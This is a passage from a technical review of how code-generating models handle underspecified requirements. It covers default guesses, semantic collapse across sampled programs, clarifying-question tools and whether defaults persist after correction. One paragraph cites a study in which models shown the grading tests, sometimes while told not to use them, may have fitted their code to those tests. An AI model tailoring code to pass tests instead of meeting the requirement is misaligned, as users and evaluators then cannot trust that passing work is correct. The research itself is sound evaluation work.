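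The estimate makes even less sense for contradictory descriptions, which add a conflicting requirement instead of leaving a detail out. With these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 12.9% of the MBPP+ tasks, a ratio of 0.16. In one rewritten task, the description specifies the first duplicate in an array and then adds that the function should return the last one. A program that follows the added words fails the tests without having filled in any default.

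### The same benchmark with different deletions

MBPP may appear harder to guess than HumanEval in the table partly because different groups edited the descriptions. Larbi and colleagues produced the underspecified MBPP versions, while *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, an April 2026 study, supplied the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench versions. Larbi and colleagues also edited HumanEval, and both groups tested some of the same models on it, so comparing their HumanEval results shows the effect of the editing.

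Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each description to omit at least one essential requirement or detail. Five researchers checked the results, and the team corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended defect. In the April 2026 study, GPT-5 mini was supposed to delete a single explicit constraint and leave everything else unchanged. A second model judged that 89% of the HumanEval deletions met this standard. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for the four models in both studies, again with the ratio in brackets.

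| Model | Rewritten as incomplete | One constraint deleted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.8 → 25.0 (0.66) | 37.2 → 29.3 (0.79) |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0 → 29.3 (0.59) | 51.2 → 42.1 (0.82) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 → 53.0 (0.70) | 72.6 → 57.3 (0.79) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 71.3 → 48.8 (0.68) | 72.0 → 61.6 (0.86) |

The two columns have nearly the same models, problems and scores on the original descriptions, yet their ratios differ by 0.09 to 0.24. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how the descriptions were edited.

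Much of this difference probably comes from input-output examples. HumanEval descriptions usually include a few, and the rewritten versions often omit them. Task 16, for instance, is to count the distinct characters in a string regardless of case, and in one of its examples 'xyzXYZ' gives 3. The incomplete version omits both the phrase about case and the examples, so a program that counts upper and lower case letters separately fits that description but fails the tests.

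In task 5 of the April 2026 study, the original asks for a number to be inserted "between every two consecutive elements" of a list, while the edited version only says to insert it "into the input list". The new wording is vague, but the example still shows that inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so a reader can tell where the number goes.

Examples in a prompt can settle even subtle points that the text leaves open. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of *n* distinct positive integers in which no two elements add up to *k*. The edited version leaves out "distinct positive". Without those words, negative numbers would be allowed and there would be no smallest sum. But the prompt still includes an example in which *n* = 2 and *k* = 6 gives 3. This rules out negative numbers, and it also rules out repeated ones, which would make the answer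 1 + 1 = 2. When an example settles the missing details like this, the model doesn't need a default, and a pass doesn't show that it guessed well.

MBPP descriptions are so short that a deletion can remove the main requirement. One original task is to check whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position, but the incomplete version reads "if two numbers differ". Another is to find the *n* smallest items in a dataset, and the incomplete version is just to find items. No conventional default would recover the original task in either case. Other deletions matter less. The incomplete version of "find the first duplicate element in a given array of integers" loses only the word "integers" and some padding.

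The number of tests may also affect the ratios. On the incomplete versions of the original MBPP, the six open models that Larbi and colleagues tested have ratios between 0.58 and 0.65. On MBPP+, which has many more tests, the ratios are between 0.43 and 0.49. The models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but lower ratios are expected if the larger test suites catch wrong readings that the original tests miss.

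GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern. Its score on MBPP fell from 38.6% to 10.4%, a ratio of 0.27. But its score on the original descriptions was already below that of Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, so something other than programming skill probably affected its results, perhaps the expected output format.

### How much detail is enough?

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the amount of detail in smaller steps. They had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed description of each problem from its reference solution, then shortened it in several ways. This produced 41 prompts per problem, ranging from the function's signature alone to the full description. Given only the signature, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B passed 28.0% of the HumanEval tasks. A summary of up to 50 words raised this to 79.9%, and one of up to 100 words raised it to 86.0%, the same score as with the full description.

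Dividing each score by the last one gives ratios of 0.33, 0.93 and 1. One model on one benchmark can therefore produce almost any ratio above a third, depending on the prompt's length. The prompt's content also matters. When Zi and colleagues removed a random fifth of the paragraphs from the detailed description, the score was 74.7%, lower than with the 50-word summary. A short prompt that keeps the main points seems to work better than a long one with paragraphs missing.

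Scores rose more slowly on ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. On its problems for OpenMP, a system for running code in parallel, the same model passed 48.3% with the signature alone, 66.7% with the original description and 96.7% with the most detailed one. Some of that gain may come from settling open points, since longer summaries covered inputs, outputs and special cases more often. But they also contained more step-by-step instructions, which do part of the programming for the model. Zi and colleagues didn't test the types of detail one at a time, so comparing pass rates can't separate the two effects.

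The signature result shows how much a function's name can reveal. One ParEval function is called `prefixSum`, so the prompt identifies the task even without a description, and a model that writes a correct program for it has taken the requirement from the name.

### When deleting text improves the score

Much of the LiveCodeBench result has a better explanation than accurate guessing. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, deleting one constraint lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval across ten models, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. For StarCoder2 15B, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 6.8% to 8.0%. The ratio of the second score to the first is 1.18, which can't be a match rate because no default can be right more than 100% of the time.

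Individual results changed much more than the averages did. When the constraint was deleted, Claude Sonnet 4 went from pass to fail on 69 LiveCodeBench problems and from fail to pass on 54, a net loss of 15 out of 1,055. Of the problems it originally solved, it still solved about 87% on LiveCodeBench and 88% on HumanEval. The two benchmarks look about equally sensitive by this count, although their ratios are 0.97 and 0.90. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the shares differ more, at about 91% on LiveCodeBench and 83% on HumanEval.

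The 69 losses can't all be blamed on the missing constraint. In the same study, another edit replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones but kept every constraint. On LiveCodeBench, this turned 64 of Claude Sonnet 4's passes into failures and 52 of its failures into passes. Rewording a long problem therefore causes nearly as many changes as deleting a constraint from it, so it is hard to tell how many of the changes are related to an open point.

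Defaults can't explain the gains in any simple way, because the model had failed when it had more information. One problem gives the lengths of the roads between some cities and asks for the length of the shortest route that visits all of them. The correct answer is twice the total road length minus the length of the longest path. With the full description, the model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. After the editors removed the statement that road lengths go up to 10⁹, it wrote the correct program.

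The proposed explanation is that the large bound and a warning about overflow together steered the model towards a memorized shortcut. The researchers read all 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's gains and attributed 19 to a constraint that suggested the wrong algorithm. In another 21, they think the constraint led the model to read the input in the wrong format. In four cases, they found no link to the deleted text. They call the study exploratory, and because the explanations were made after the fact, some of the apparent links could be coincidences.

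The road example also shows that not every deletion leaves a problem underspecified. The bound limits which inputs can occur, but it doesn't affect the correct answer for any of them. Removing it can make a program slower or faster, or lead the model to try a different approach, but it doesn't make the required output ambiguous. Among the 27 LiveCodeBench problems where a deletion helped at least two models, 20 had lost a bound on values or sizes. To the extent that other deletions were of this kind, a ratio near 1 means the models had nothing to guess.

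### Conventions, memory and the choice of target

When a deletion leaves a requirement open, whether the default matches what was wanted depends on whether the missing detail was conventional. HumanEval task 12 asks for the longest string in a list, with the first one winning a tie and None for an empty list. If an editor deletes these details, the generated code will very likely still handle ties as intended, since code generators usually take the first candidate. Whether it will return None for an empty list is less certain. Task 161 asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case but reverses the string if it contains no letters, and nobody would choose the reversal by default.

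A model might still get task 161 right without the deleted sentence, because HumanEval has been public since 2021. The April 2026 study cites an earlier finding that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with common training datasets. A model that has memorized the original problem can fill in the missing sentence. That would raise the ratio, but it isn't evidence of what the model would do with a new requirement.

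Function names may trigger this kind of recall. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% on the original HumanEval and 96.3% when the descriptions were reworded but the function names were kept. Its score fell to 89.0% when the names were changed as well. The drop is consistent with the model recalling problems by name, but it doesn't prove memorization, because the names also describe what the functions should do.

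Memorization doesn't explain the whole pattern. MBPP is as old and as public as HumanEval, yet it has the lowest ratios. The LiveCodeBench problems that Richter and Papadakis used are newer than the models' training data, but their ratios are among the highest. The remaining examples and the size of the deletions explain these results better.

Finally, the match rate depends on who chose the target, since the same program can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Pawagi and Kumar's contest was meant to produce a low match rate. In a benchmark, whoever wrote the reference solution may have followed the same conventions as the model. In Mitsui's tasks, the target was a house rule.

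For this reason, neither code generators in general nor any particular model has a single match rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates of 49% on incomplete MBPP+ tasks and 95% on HumanEval+ each depend on what was deleted from the tasks and which tests were used. Users can't infer from either figure how often the model will guess correctly on their own requests. Estimating that would require a record of what people wanted when they wrote an incomplete requirement, and none of these studies collected one.

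## Does sampling, testing or review reveal that the model guessed?

A finished program doesn't show which details came from the requirement and which the model filled in. One possible way to find out is to send the model the same requirement several times and compare the programs. Their text will usually differ because language models choose their output partly at random, but they should behave alike on any point the requirement settles. If the requirement leaves a point open, the programs may handle it differently, and that disagreement would reveal the gap.

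### Turning disagreement into a question

*Guardrails* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023) describes GuardRails, an early tool based on this idea, built for beginners and their teachers. The paper illustrates the problem with `first_nonzero`, a function that should return the first non-zero value in a list of decimal numbers. The prompt included one example, in which [0.0, 3.7, 0.0] gives 3.7, but it didn't cover lists without a non-zero value. For such lists, GitHub Copilot's suggestions variously raised a ValueError, returned 0.0, or raised a different kind of error.

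GuardRails looks for inputs that expose such differences. For `first_nonzero`, it works like this:

1. It collects Copilot's suggestions and keeps those that are valid Python, which leaves five programs.
2. It adds ten mutants, which are copies of these programs with small automatic changes, such as a different comparison operator.
3. It runs all fifteen programs on many generated inputs and records any input that makes a program fail. This step finds the empty list.
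4. It discards the programs that fail the example in the prompt. Five remain.
5. It compares the remaining programs in pairs and searches for inputs on which their results differ. This step finds [nan].
6. It shows the programmer the recorded inputs and leaves the expected outputs blank.

The value in step 5, NaN or "not a number", is what decimal arithmetic produces when a result is undefined. Whether NaN should count as non-zero is an open question, but the two programs that Pawagi and Kumar describe in detail treat it the same way, and both return NaN for [nan]. GuardRails reports a difference because NaN is not equal to anything, including itself. With ordinary values, GuardRails would miss an assumption that all of Copilot's programs shared unless a mutant happened to break it.

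Pawagi and Kumar tested GuardRails on 15 functions with one to three known ambiguities each, and compared it with asking Copilot's chat feature to write tests. Counting the best of five runs, GuardRails found 69% of the ambiguities from the function's signature alone and 93% when the prompt also contained a description and several examples. The chat feature found 49% and 68%. These figures don't show how many irrelevant inputs the tools suggested.

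For `first_nonzero`, the chat feature's tests expected `None` for an empty list, although none of the three kinds of program returned `None`. The chat feature didn't flag this expectation as an assumption.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that goes one step further and writes the question for the user. A model first proposes some test inputs, and the system makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It then samples 25 programs and runs them on these inputs. If all the outputs match, it treats the requirement as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise it groups the programs by their outputs, shows the model one from each group, and prompts it to work out which part of the requirement caused the difference and ask about it. The system then adds the user's answers to the requirement and generates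 a new program.

ClarifyGPT asks the user a clarifying question only when its sampled programs behave differently. For example, "sort a list of elements" doesn't specify the direction, but if all 25 samples sort in ascending order, ClarifyGPT won't ask which direction the user wants.

In encouraging early results, ClarifyGPT mostly agreed with people about which requirements were ambiguous. Using GPT-4, it flagged 140 of the 427 requirements in a hand-checked version of MBPP, and ten participants labelled 141 of the 427 as ambiguous. Mu and colleagues report precision and recall of about 88%, which implies that 124 requirements were in both sets. After people answered ClarifyGPT's questions, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%.

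Two details of the study make these numbers less convincing. The participants could see the benchmark's test cases while they answered questions about the flagged requirements, so their answers could reveal exactly what the tests required. The same participants also labelled the requirements. If they answered the questions first, they already knew when they labelled which requirements the system had flagged as ambiguous.

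### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind these tools in July 2026. They call it semantic collapse when all the programs sampled from a model behave alike even though the requirement allows several readings. The collapse is benign if the shared reading is the target and detrimental if it isn't.

Suppose every program a model writes for the running example returns None for [0]. The collapse is benign if the user wants None and detrimental if the user wants -1. The programs are identical in both cases, so the user can't tell which case it is by comparing them.

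Let supp(*d*) be the set of different behaviours the model can produce for a description *d*, and let I(*d*) be the set of feasible readings of *d*. Collapse means that supp(*d*) has only one member although I(*d*) has more than one. It is benign when supp(*d*) = {P\*} and detrimental when supp(*d*) = {P′} with P′ ≠ P\*.

To detect collapse, Richter and Papadakis sample programs one at a time, run each on a set of test inputs, and compare its outputs with the first program's. If any output differs, they stop, because the model has produced two behaviours. If they find no difference after a fixed number of programs, *k*, they count the task as collapsed.

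A single disagreement is enough to refute collapse, but agreement never quite proves it, since the next program could be different. The remaining uncertainty depends on *k*. Suppose that a share ε of the programs the model might write behave differently from the ones seen so far. The probability that *k* independent samples all miss them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this probability at or below δ, one needs

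$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 298.1, so *k* = 299, which Richter and Papadakis round to 300. It therefore takes about 300 matching programs to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the model's programs would behave differently. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task.

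By the same formula, ten matching programs only rule out, at 95% confidence, alternatives that make up more than about 26% of the model's output. With 25 matching programs, that threshold falls to about 11%. If one in five of the model's programs returns -1, a sample of ten will still contain none that do about 11% of the time.

Even 300 matching programs would only show what this model tends to write. They wouldn't show that the requirement has only one reading.

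### How often the samples agree

Richter and Papadakis applied this procedure to the three models and the underspecified benchmarks used for the match rate estimates in the previous section. The table shows the percentage of MBPP+ tasks that counted as collapsed after 10 and after 25 samples.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8 → 52.6 | 66.1 → 59.5 | 64.6 → 61.6 |
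| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3 → 43.9 | 56.1 → 48.4 | 57.1 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.0 → 23.8 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 57.4 → 50.0 |

With ten samples, between 50% and 73% of the tasks showed no disagreement, so a tool like ClarifyGPT would ask no questions about them. The large drop for Qwen3 on the ambiguous tasks shows that ten samples can be far too few. In the other eight cells, fifteen more samples changed the result by less than eight percentage points.

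Some of this agreement is harmless, because the model may have chosen the right reading. Richter and Papadakis count a collapse as detrimental if none of the sampled programs passes the benchmark's tests. With the original descriptions, detrimental collapse occurred on about 3% of HumanEval+ tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP+ tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. With the underspecified versions of MBPP+, it occurred on 23% to 55% of tasks.

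The study reports both rates for GPT-4.1 mini on each underspecified benchmark at ten samples. Dividing one by the other shows how often the samples were wrong when they all agreed.

| Underspecified benchmark | Collapsed (%) | Detrimental (%) | Share of collapses that were detrimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 46% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 58% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 87% |
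| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 11.0 | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3 | 31.9 | 60% |

Agreement was a fairly good sign of correctness on HumanEval+, where the remaining examples often settle the missing detail. On the incomplete MBPP+ tasks, the agreed answer was wrong more often than right. Users don't know which benchmark their request most resembles, so they can't reliably estimate correctness from agreement.

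This also affects systems that don't ask questions. Some generate many programs and choose one that behaves the same way as most of the others. That helps when incorrect programs fail in different ways and correct ones agree, but if every program is based on the same wrong reading of the requirement, the system has no correct one to choose.

### How much of this is guessing?

Some collapses in these experiments don't involve a hidden guess. The missing details are artificial, and some edits hardly changed the task, like the one that removed little more than the word "integers". A good code generator should produce ten programs that behave alike on such a task. The share of collapsed tasks therefore overstates how often sampling misses a real gap, though it's hard to say by how much.

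The detrimental cases have a different problem, because a program can fail the tests even when the model hasn't guessed wrongly. This matters most for LiveCodeBench, where the three models failed most of the problems even with the full descriptions. Removing details left the rate of detrimental collapse unchanged or slightly lower, at 0.92 to 1.00 times the original. Most of the collapse there is probably plain error, with the model making the same mistake on a hard problem every time. But on MBPP+ the edits multiplied the rate by 1.45 to 5.53, so the missing or conflicting details clearly mattered.

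The rates for the original benchmarks also mix several causes. Some of the MBPP+ cases come from defective task descriptions, as in task 294, but others may be coding mistakes.

The choice of test inputs matters too. Richter and Papadakis used the inputs from the benchmarks' own tests, which a user wouldn't have. When they used 1,000 generated inputs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, the rate of detrimental collapse rose by factors of 1.03 to 1.14 on most of the underspecified benchmarks and fell by about half on LiveCodeBench. Better inputs can therefore reveal some hidden differences, but not an alternative that no sampled program implements.

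Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helps somewhat. Low values make a model repeat its most probable output. When Richter and Papadakis raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1 mini, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP+ fell from 15.1% to 10.3%, at no extra cost. They also varied sessions and access keys to prevent model providers from returning stored answers. Collapse also occurred with Qwen3, whose weights are public.

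### What clarifying questions fix

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, using GPT-4.1 mini as the code generator and another model as the user. The simulated user had access to the target. Until all the samples agreed, the code generator generated a question, added the answer to the description and sampled again.

| Underspecified benchmark | Pass rate before questions | After questions | With the original description |
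|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

The questions recovered nearly all of the loss on HumanEval+, but less than half of the loss on ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, for two reasons. On 23.0% of those tasks, the samples agreed on a wrong program from the start, so the model never asked the user a question. On roughly another 26%, the model asked at least one question and still ended with a wrong program.

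The second group exists partly because the questions come from differences between the samples. If two programs share a fundamental misreading and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about the empty list. The user can answer it correctly without correcting the misreading.

Richter and Papadakis report that the share of wrong answers on these tasks fell from 63.6% before any questions to 48.7% at the end of the conversation. Detrimental collapse, however, rose from 23.0% before any questions to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end. By then, all the samples agreed on every task, so every remaining wrong answer counted as a detrimental collapse. The questions improved the code, but they also removed the disagreement that could have warned the user about the remaining errors.

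### Why Orchid shows more disagreement

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The paper, by a different group from *What Prompts Don't Say*, emphasises how much programs for the same ambiguous requirement differ. Its benchmark, Orchid, contains 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, another collection of Python tasks, with four ambiguous versions of each.

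Each version introduces a different kind of ambiguity. In one, a function should keep the strings that contain a given "pattern", which could mean literal text or a regular expression (a formula that describes many possible texts). Given the pattern "a\*" and the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b", a function that looks for the literal text keeps none of them, while one that treats the pattern as a regular expression keeps at least the first three.

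Yang and colleagues generated five programs per requirement and measured the conflict rate, the share of program pairs whose results differ on at least one test. The next table gives the average rates for the HumanEval+ tasks. The last column is a lower bound calculated from the rate for ambiguous requirements.

| Model | Original requirements (%) | Ambiguous requirements (%) | Ambiguous requirements without any conflict |
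|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.09 | 28.29 | at least 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 17.45 | at least 56% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.83 | 21.16 | at least 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.67 | 22.07 | at least 45% |
| CodeLlama | 23.96 | 38.61 | at least 3% |

At most 71% of the requirements can have led to any conflict among GPT-4's five programs. Five programs form ten pairs. If one program differs from the other four and those four agree, four of the ten pairs conflict, so the lowest conflict rate above zero is 40%. GPT-4's average rate was 28.29%, and 28.29/40 is about 71%. The true share was probably lower, since a split of two against three gives 60%.

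The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Average disagreement over pairs can double even when many requirements produce no disagreement. Both happen in Richter and Papadakis's data, where missing details made Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, yet more than half of the underspecified MBPP+ tasks collapsed. Averages can show that ambiguity has an effect, but a user with one requirement needs to know whether that requirement will trigger a warning.

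Orchid also shows that disagreement is weak evidence of ambiguity. GPT-4's programs conflicted half as often on the original requirements as on the ambiguous ones, and the conflicts on the original requirements presumably come mostly from bugs. Comparing different models produces even more conflicts of this kind. When Yang and colleagues pooled the programs of five models on 164 BigCodeBench tasks, 51.04% of pairs conflicted on the original requirements and 57.28% on the ambiguous ones. Checking one model's program against another's would therefore flag clear requirements about as often as ambiguous ones.

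Asking the models directly didn't work well either. Yang and colleagues showed them original requirements and ambiguous versions, and asked whether each was ambiguous. For most models, only about half of the requirements they flagged were ambiguous versions. A model that flagged everything would have had the same precision, because the two kinds were equally common. On HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 flagged 98.8% of the versions with omitted details, but its precision of 51.3% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the originals.

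Some of those flags may have been justified, since the original descriptions also leave some points open. Yang and colleagues used models released between March 2023 and January 2025, so current models may be better at this.

### Generated tests and reviews

Tests could in principle expose a default that all the samples share. Mitsui checked this with the 40 tasks from the previous section and their pairs of reference programs. Three models each wrote five test suites per task from the requirement alone, 600 in total. Mitsui ran every suite on both reference programs and called a suite silent if no test passed on one program and failed on the other.

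In the sphere task, for instance, a suite that only tries positive radii is silent. Overall, 42.7% of the suites were silent, ranging from 31.0% to 49.5% by model. When a program passes a silent suite, the user learns nothing about how the program settled the open point.

The other suites contain a separating test, but it may not help, because the model that wrote it also had to choose the expected result, just as Copilot's chat feature chose None for `first_nonzero`. If the same model makes the same choice in its code, the test passes and the default looks confirmed. Writing the tests after the code may make this worse. Mitsui cites earlier research in which models generating tests tended to record what a program did instead of what it should do.

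Reviews of finished code did worse. For ten of the tasks, Mitsui gave a model the requirement, the tests and the program, and asked where the program might differ from what the user intended. Only 4 of 30 reviews named the open point, compared with all 30 when the model reviewed the requirement instead. This may be because a finished program presents a single answer, and nothing in it prompts the reviewer to think of another.

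However, the user has to read through every point that a review raises. The reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the one that Mitsui had in mind. The others aren't necessarily false alarms, since even a short requirement can leave several things open. The perfect score may also overstate how well review works, because the test used only ten small functions and a model drafted their open points, so they are points that models can recognise.

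Mitsui's own method tries to make such a list more useful. For each point, the model writes two programs that settle it differently and proposes an input that should make their outputs differ. Running both programs shows whether they do. Without this check, models often propose inputs that don't distinguish the two programs, such as [3, 1, 2] to test whether a function that returns the smallest number also reorders its list. The function returns 1 either way, so the difference would show only if the list were inspected afterwards.

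With the check, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that separated the reference programs on 37 of the 40 tasks. This method can work despite semantic collapse because the model has to write the alternative on purpose. The user gets a concrete choice between two results for the same input. But only 37% to 40% of the points that passed the check concerned the intended one, so users would still have to make several other choices, including some they may not care about.

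## Does the default give way once the missing detail is supplied?

Suppose the hidden tests for the running example expect -1 for [0], and a generated program returns None. The model may have guessed wrong because the requirement didn't mention missing values, or it may have used its default even though the requirement specified -1. The same test fails in both cases, but only the second counts against the model's ability to follow a specification. An evaluator can distinguish them by adding the missing detail to the requirement and grading a new program.

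*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify vague instructions, tested GPT-4o with and without the missing details. The model's pass@1 was 8.94% with ambiguous instructions and 89.02% after a source that knew the intended behaviour resolved the ambiguities. Most of the original failures therefore came from missing information. Defaults that persisted after clarification can explain failures on at most 11% of the tasks, and ordinary bugs probably account for some of those. But this average can hide particular details on which the model keeps its default even when told otherwise.

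### Correcting a program with examples

Nandan and Kumar found one such point with their tool for asking users about specific inputs. They call the method ARHF, for Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback. It starts from a function's signature, a short description and at least one example, and has three components:

1. **Initial code generation.** A model writes a candidate program.
2. **Test input generation.** The model proposes inputs on which the description may be ambiguous, and CrossHair, a tool that analyses Python code, adds edge cases. ARHF runs the candidate on these inputs and shows the programmer the results. The programmer accepts each output or replaces it with the right one.
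3. **Code correction.** If any outputs were wrong, the model revises the candidate to fit the corrected examples.

ARHF then presents whichever of the two programs passes more examples, or the newer one if they tie. All components used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. Nobody tells the model the general rule, so it has to infer it from the examples.

Nandan and Kumar wrote three problems and made each reasonable reading the target in turn, with 25 runs per reading. A reading that the model favours is therefore right in some runs and wrong in others. They took three more problems from the university course that Denny and colleagues studied. Each has 16 readings, but they used only the course's own reading as the target, in 100 runs.

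| Problem | Readings used as the target | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the smallest digit in a string | 4 | 100 of 100 |
| Lowest frequency of any value in a list | 3 | 70 of 75 |
| Number of digits in a number | 2 | 25 of 50 |
| Count of integers between a and b | 1 | 95 of 100 |
| Smallest even value | 1 | 61 of 100 |
| First vowel in a string | 1 | 0 of 100 |

Code generators can drop a default completely once the missing detail is supplied. In the smallest-digit problem, one target returns the string's length when there are no digits. No common convention suggests this, but all 25 programs for that target were correct.

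On the digit-counting problem, by contrast, the model kept its default even when a corrected example contradicted it. The problem's description is "Count the number of digits in n", and its example, in which 123 gives 3, doesn't show whether repeated digits count. For 112, a program that counts every digit returns 3 and one that counts unique digits returns 2. All 25 programs were correct when the target was to count every digit, but none were when it was to count unique digits, because all 25 still counted every digit. The test inputs separated the two readings in every run, so the model always had at least one corrected example that contradicted its program.

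This is the clearest case of a default persisting after correction, but it is an odd test because few readers would think that "the number of digits" leaves open whether repeats count. The corrected examples conflicted with the plain meaning of the description and with the function's name, `num_digits`, so the requirement was closer to contradictory than incomplete. The model also had only one attempt at the correction, and Nandan and Kumar regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

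The first-vowel problem has a worse score but is weaker evidence that the default persists. The program should return whichever vowel in the word comes first in the order a, e, i, o, u, ignoring case. Denny and colleagues give the example of "pear", which should return 'a' although 'e' comes earlier in the word. In 95% of runs, ARHF's final program instead returned the vowel that comes first in the string. The initial example, in which 'apple' gives 'a', fits both readings, and ARHF's inputs distinguished them in only 12% of runs. In the other 88%, the model never received the missing detail. However, the 12 runs with a distinguishing input also failed, and in at least 7 of them the final program must have returned the first vowel in the string (95 + 12 − 100).

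Similar arithmetic applies to the smallest even value. Across 100 runs with 15 alternative readings each, the example inputs ruled out 1,473 of the 1,500 alternatives. The remaining 27 could affect at most 27 runs, but 39 runs failed. In at least 12 runs, therefore, the program was wrong even though the examples ruled out every other reading on the list.

### Stating the decision

Mitsui tested newer models a year later, using pairs of reference programs to identify which interpretation the code followed. To see whether guidance changes a default, Mitsui kept only the tasks on which the default did not match the target. Each prompt began with a general rule in prose, such as that invalid input must raise an exception. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the rule on 9 of its 10 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 10 of its 11, where following the rule on a task meant that at least three of five programs complied.

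Mitsui also tried a more concrete record, called a decision pin. It consists of the open point, an input on which the possible readings differ, and the required result for that input. In the pin for the volume of a sphere, the open point is how to treat a negative radius, and `volume_sphere(-2)` must raise a ValueError. All 105 programs written with a pin gave the required result, as did another 105 written when the prompt also contained eleven unrelated rules.

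But Mitsui acknowledges that the score of 210 out of 210 is confounded, because the prompt included the same input that decided the grade. A program could pass by treating -2 as a special case and still return a negative volume for -3.

Showing models the tests can raise their scores considerably. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 difficult Python tasks. Pass@1 ranged from 15.5% to 24.4% with the description alone, and from 37.2% to 54.7% when the prompt also included all the grading tests. The higher range includes runs in which the prompt forbade using the tests. The models may have improved by understanding the requirement better or by fitting their code to the tests.

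Mitsui therefore graded the programs on a second input that the pin didn't mention. This input had to use different arguments from the pin and produce different outputs from the two reference programs, and the model's default had to conflict with the target on it too. Nine tasks qualified for Claude Sonnet 5 and ten for GPT-5.5. Mitsui later added a third kind of guidance, a prose rule that states exactly when it applies.

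| Guidance in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | 8 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Decision pin | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Rule that states its scope | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |

Before the experiment, Mitsui set the condition that pins must beat the general rule on both models, and they didn't. The only difference between pins and the rule came from a function that compares two lists. The general rule doesn't say whether lists of different lengths are invalid input, and Claude Sonnet 5 didn't treat them as invalid. A pin with a different pair of unequal-length lists fixed this, but so did the sentence "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError". The improvement apparently came from the extra information, whether it was given as an example or as prose.

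The general rule also failed, for the same reason, on an input that was named in the pin. A function had to check whether a number is a Woodall number, meaning a number of the form *n* × 2ⁿ − 1 for a positive integer *n*. Most of the programs returned False for 0, although they were supposed to raise an exception. Zero isn't a Woodall number, so False is a defensible answer, and the rule doesn't classify 0 as invalid. It therefore seems unfair to call this a refusal to follow the rule.

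### When one rule overturns another decision

A rule with unclear scope can also change behaviour that was already right. In Mitsui's example, `octagonal_number` computes n(3n − 2). The formula is normally used for whole numbers, but the recorded decision was to preserve the input's numeric type, so the function should accept decimals. For 3.5, it should return 3.5 × 8.5 = 29.75. Both models returned this value by default and when the prompt contained only the rule about preserving the type.

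When the prompt contained all twelve of Mitsui's rules, both models added a check that rejects anything except a whole number, so `octagonal_number(3.5)` raised a TypeError. To find the cause, Mitsui removed the other eleven rules one at a time. Only removing the rule on invalid input made both models' code return 29.75 again. That rule lists "type violations" among the things that must raise an exception, and the models apparently treated a decimal number as one.

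The rule about preserving the type and the rule on invalid input conflict only if a decimal counts as a type violation, which neither rule specifies. Mitsui asked each model five times which existing rules would conflict with the type rule, and neither model ever named the rule on invalid input. Running the function on 3.5 exposed the problem immediately.

This damage was rare, affecting 3 of the 51 combinations of task and model on which the default already matched the target, and the same rule caused all three cases. It still complicates any before-and-after comparison, because a clarification meant for one open point can break another that the model had guessed correctly. The models received the decision about `octagonal_number` as prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pin would have protected it.

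### Rules compared with examples

Nandan and Kumar's results look much worse than Mitsui's, but the studies used different tasks and models and supplied the missing detail differently. Nandan and Kumar gave Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, corrected examples without an explanation. Mitsui gave newer models either a rule or an example together with the name of the open point.

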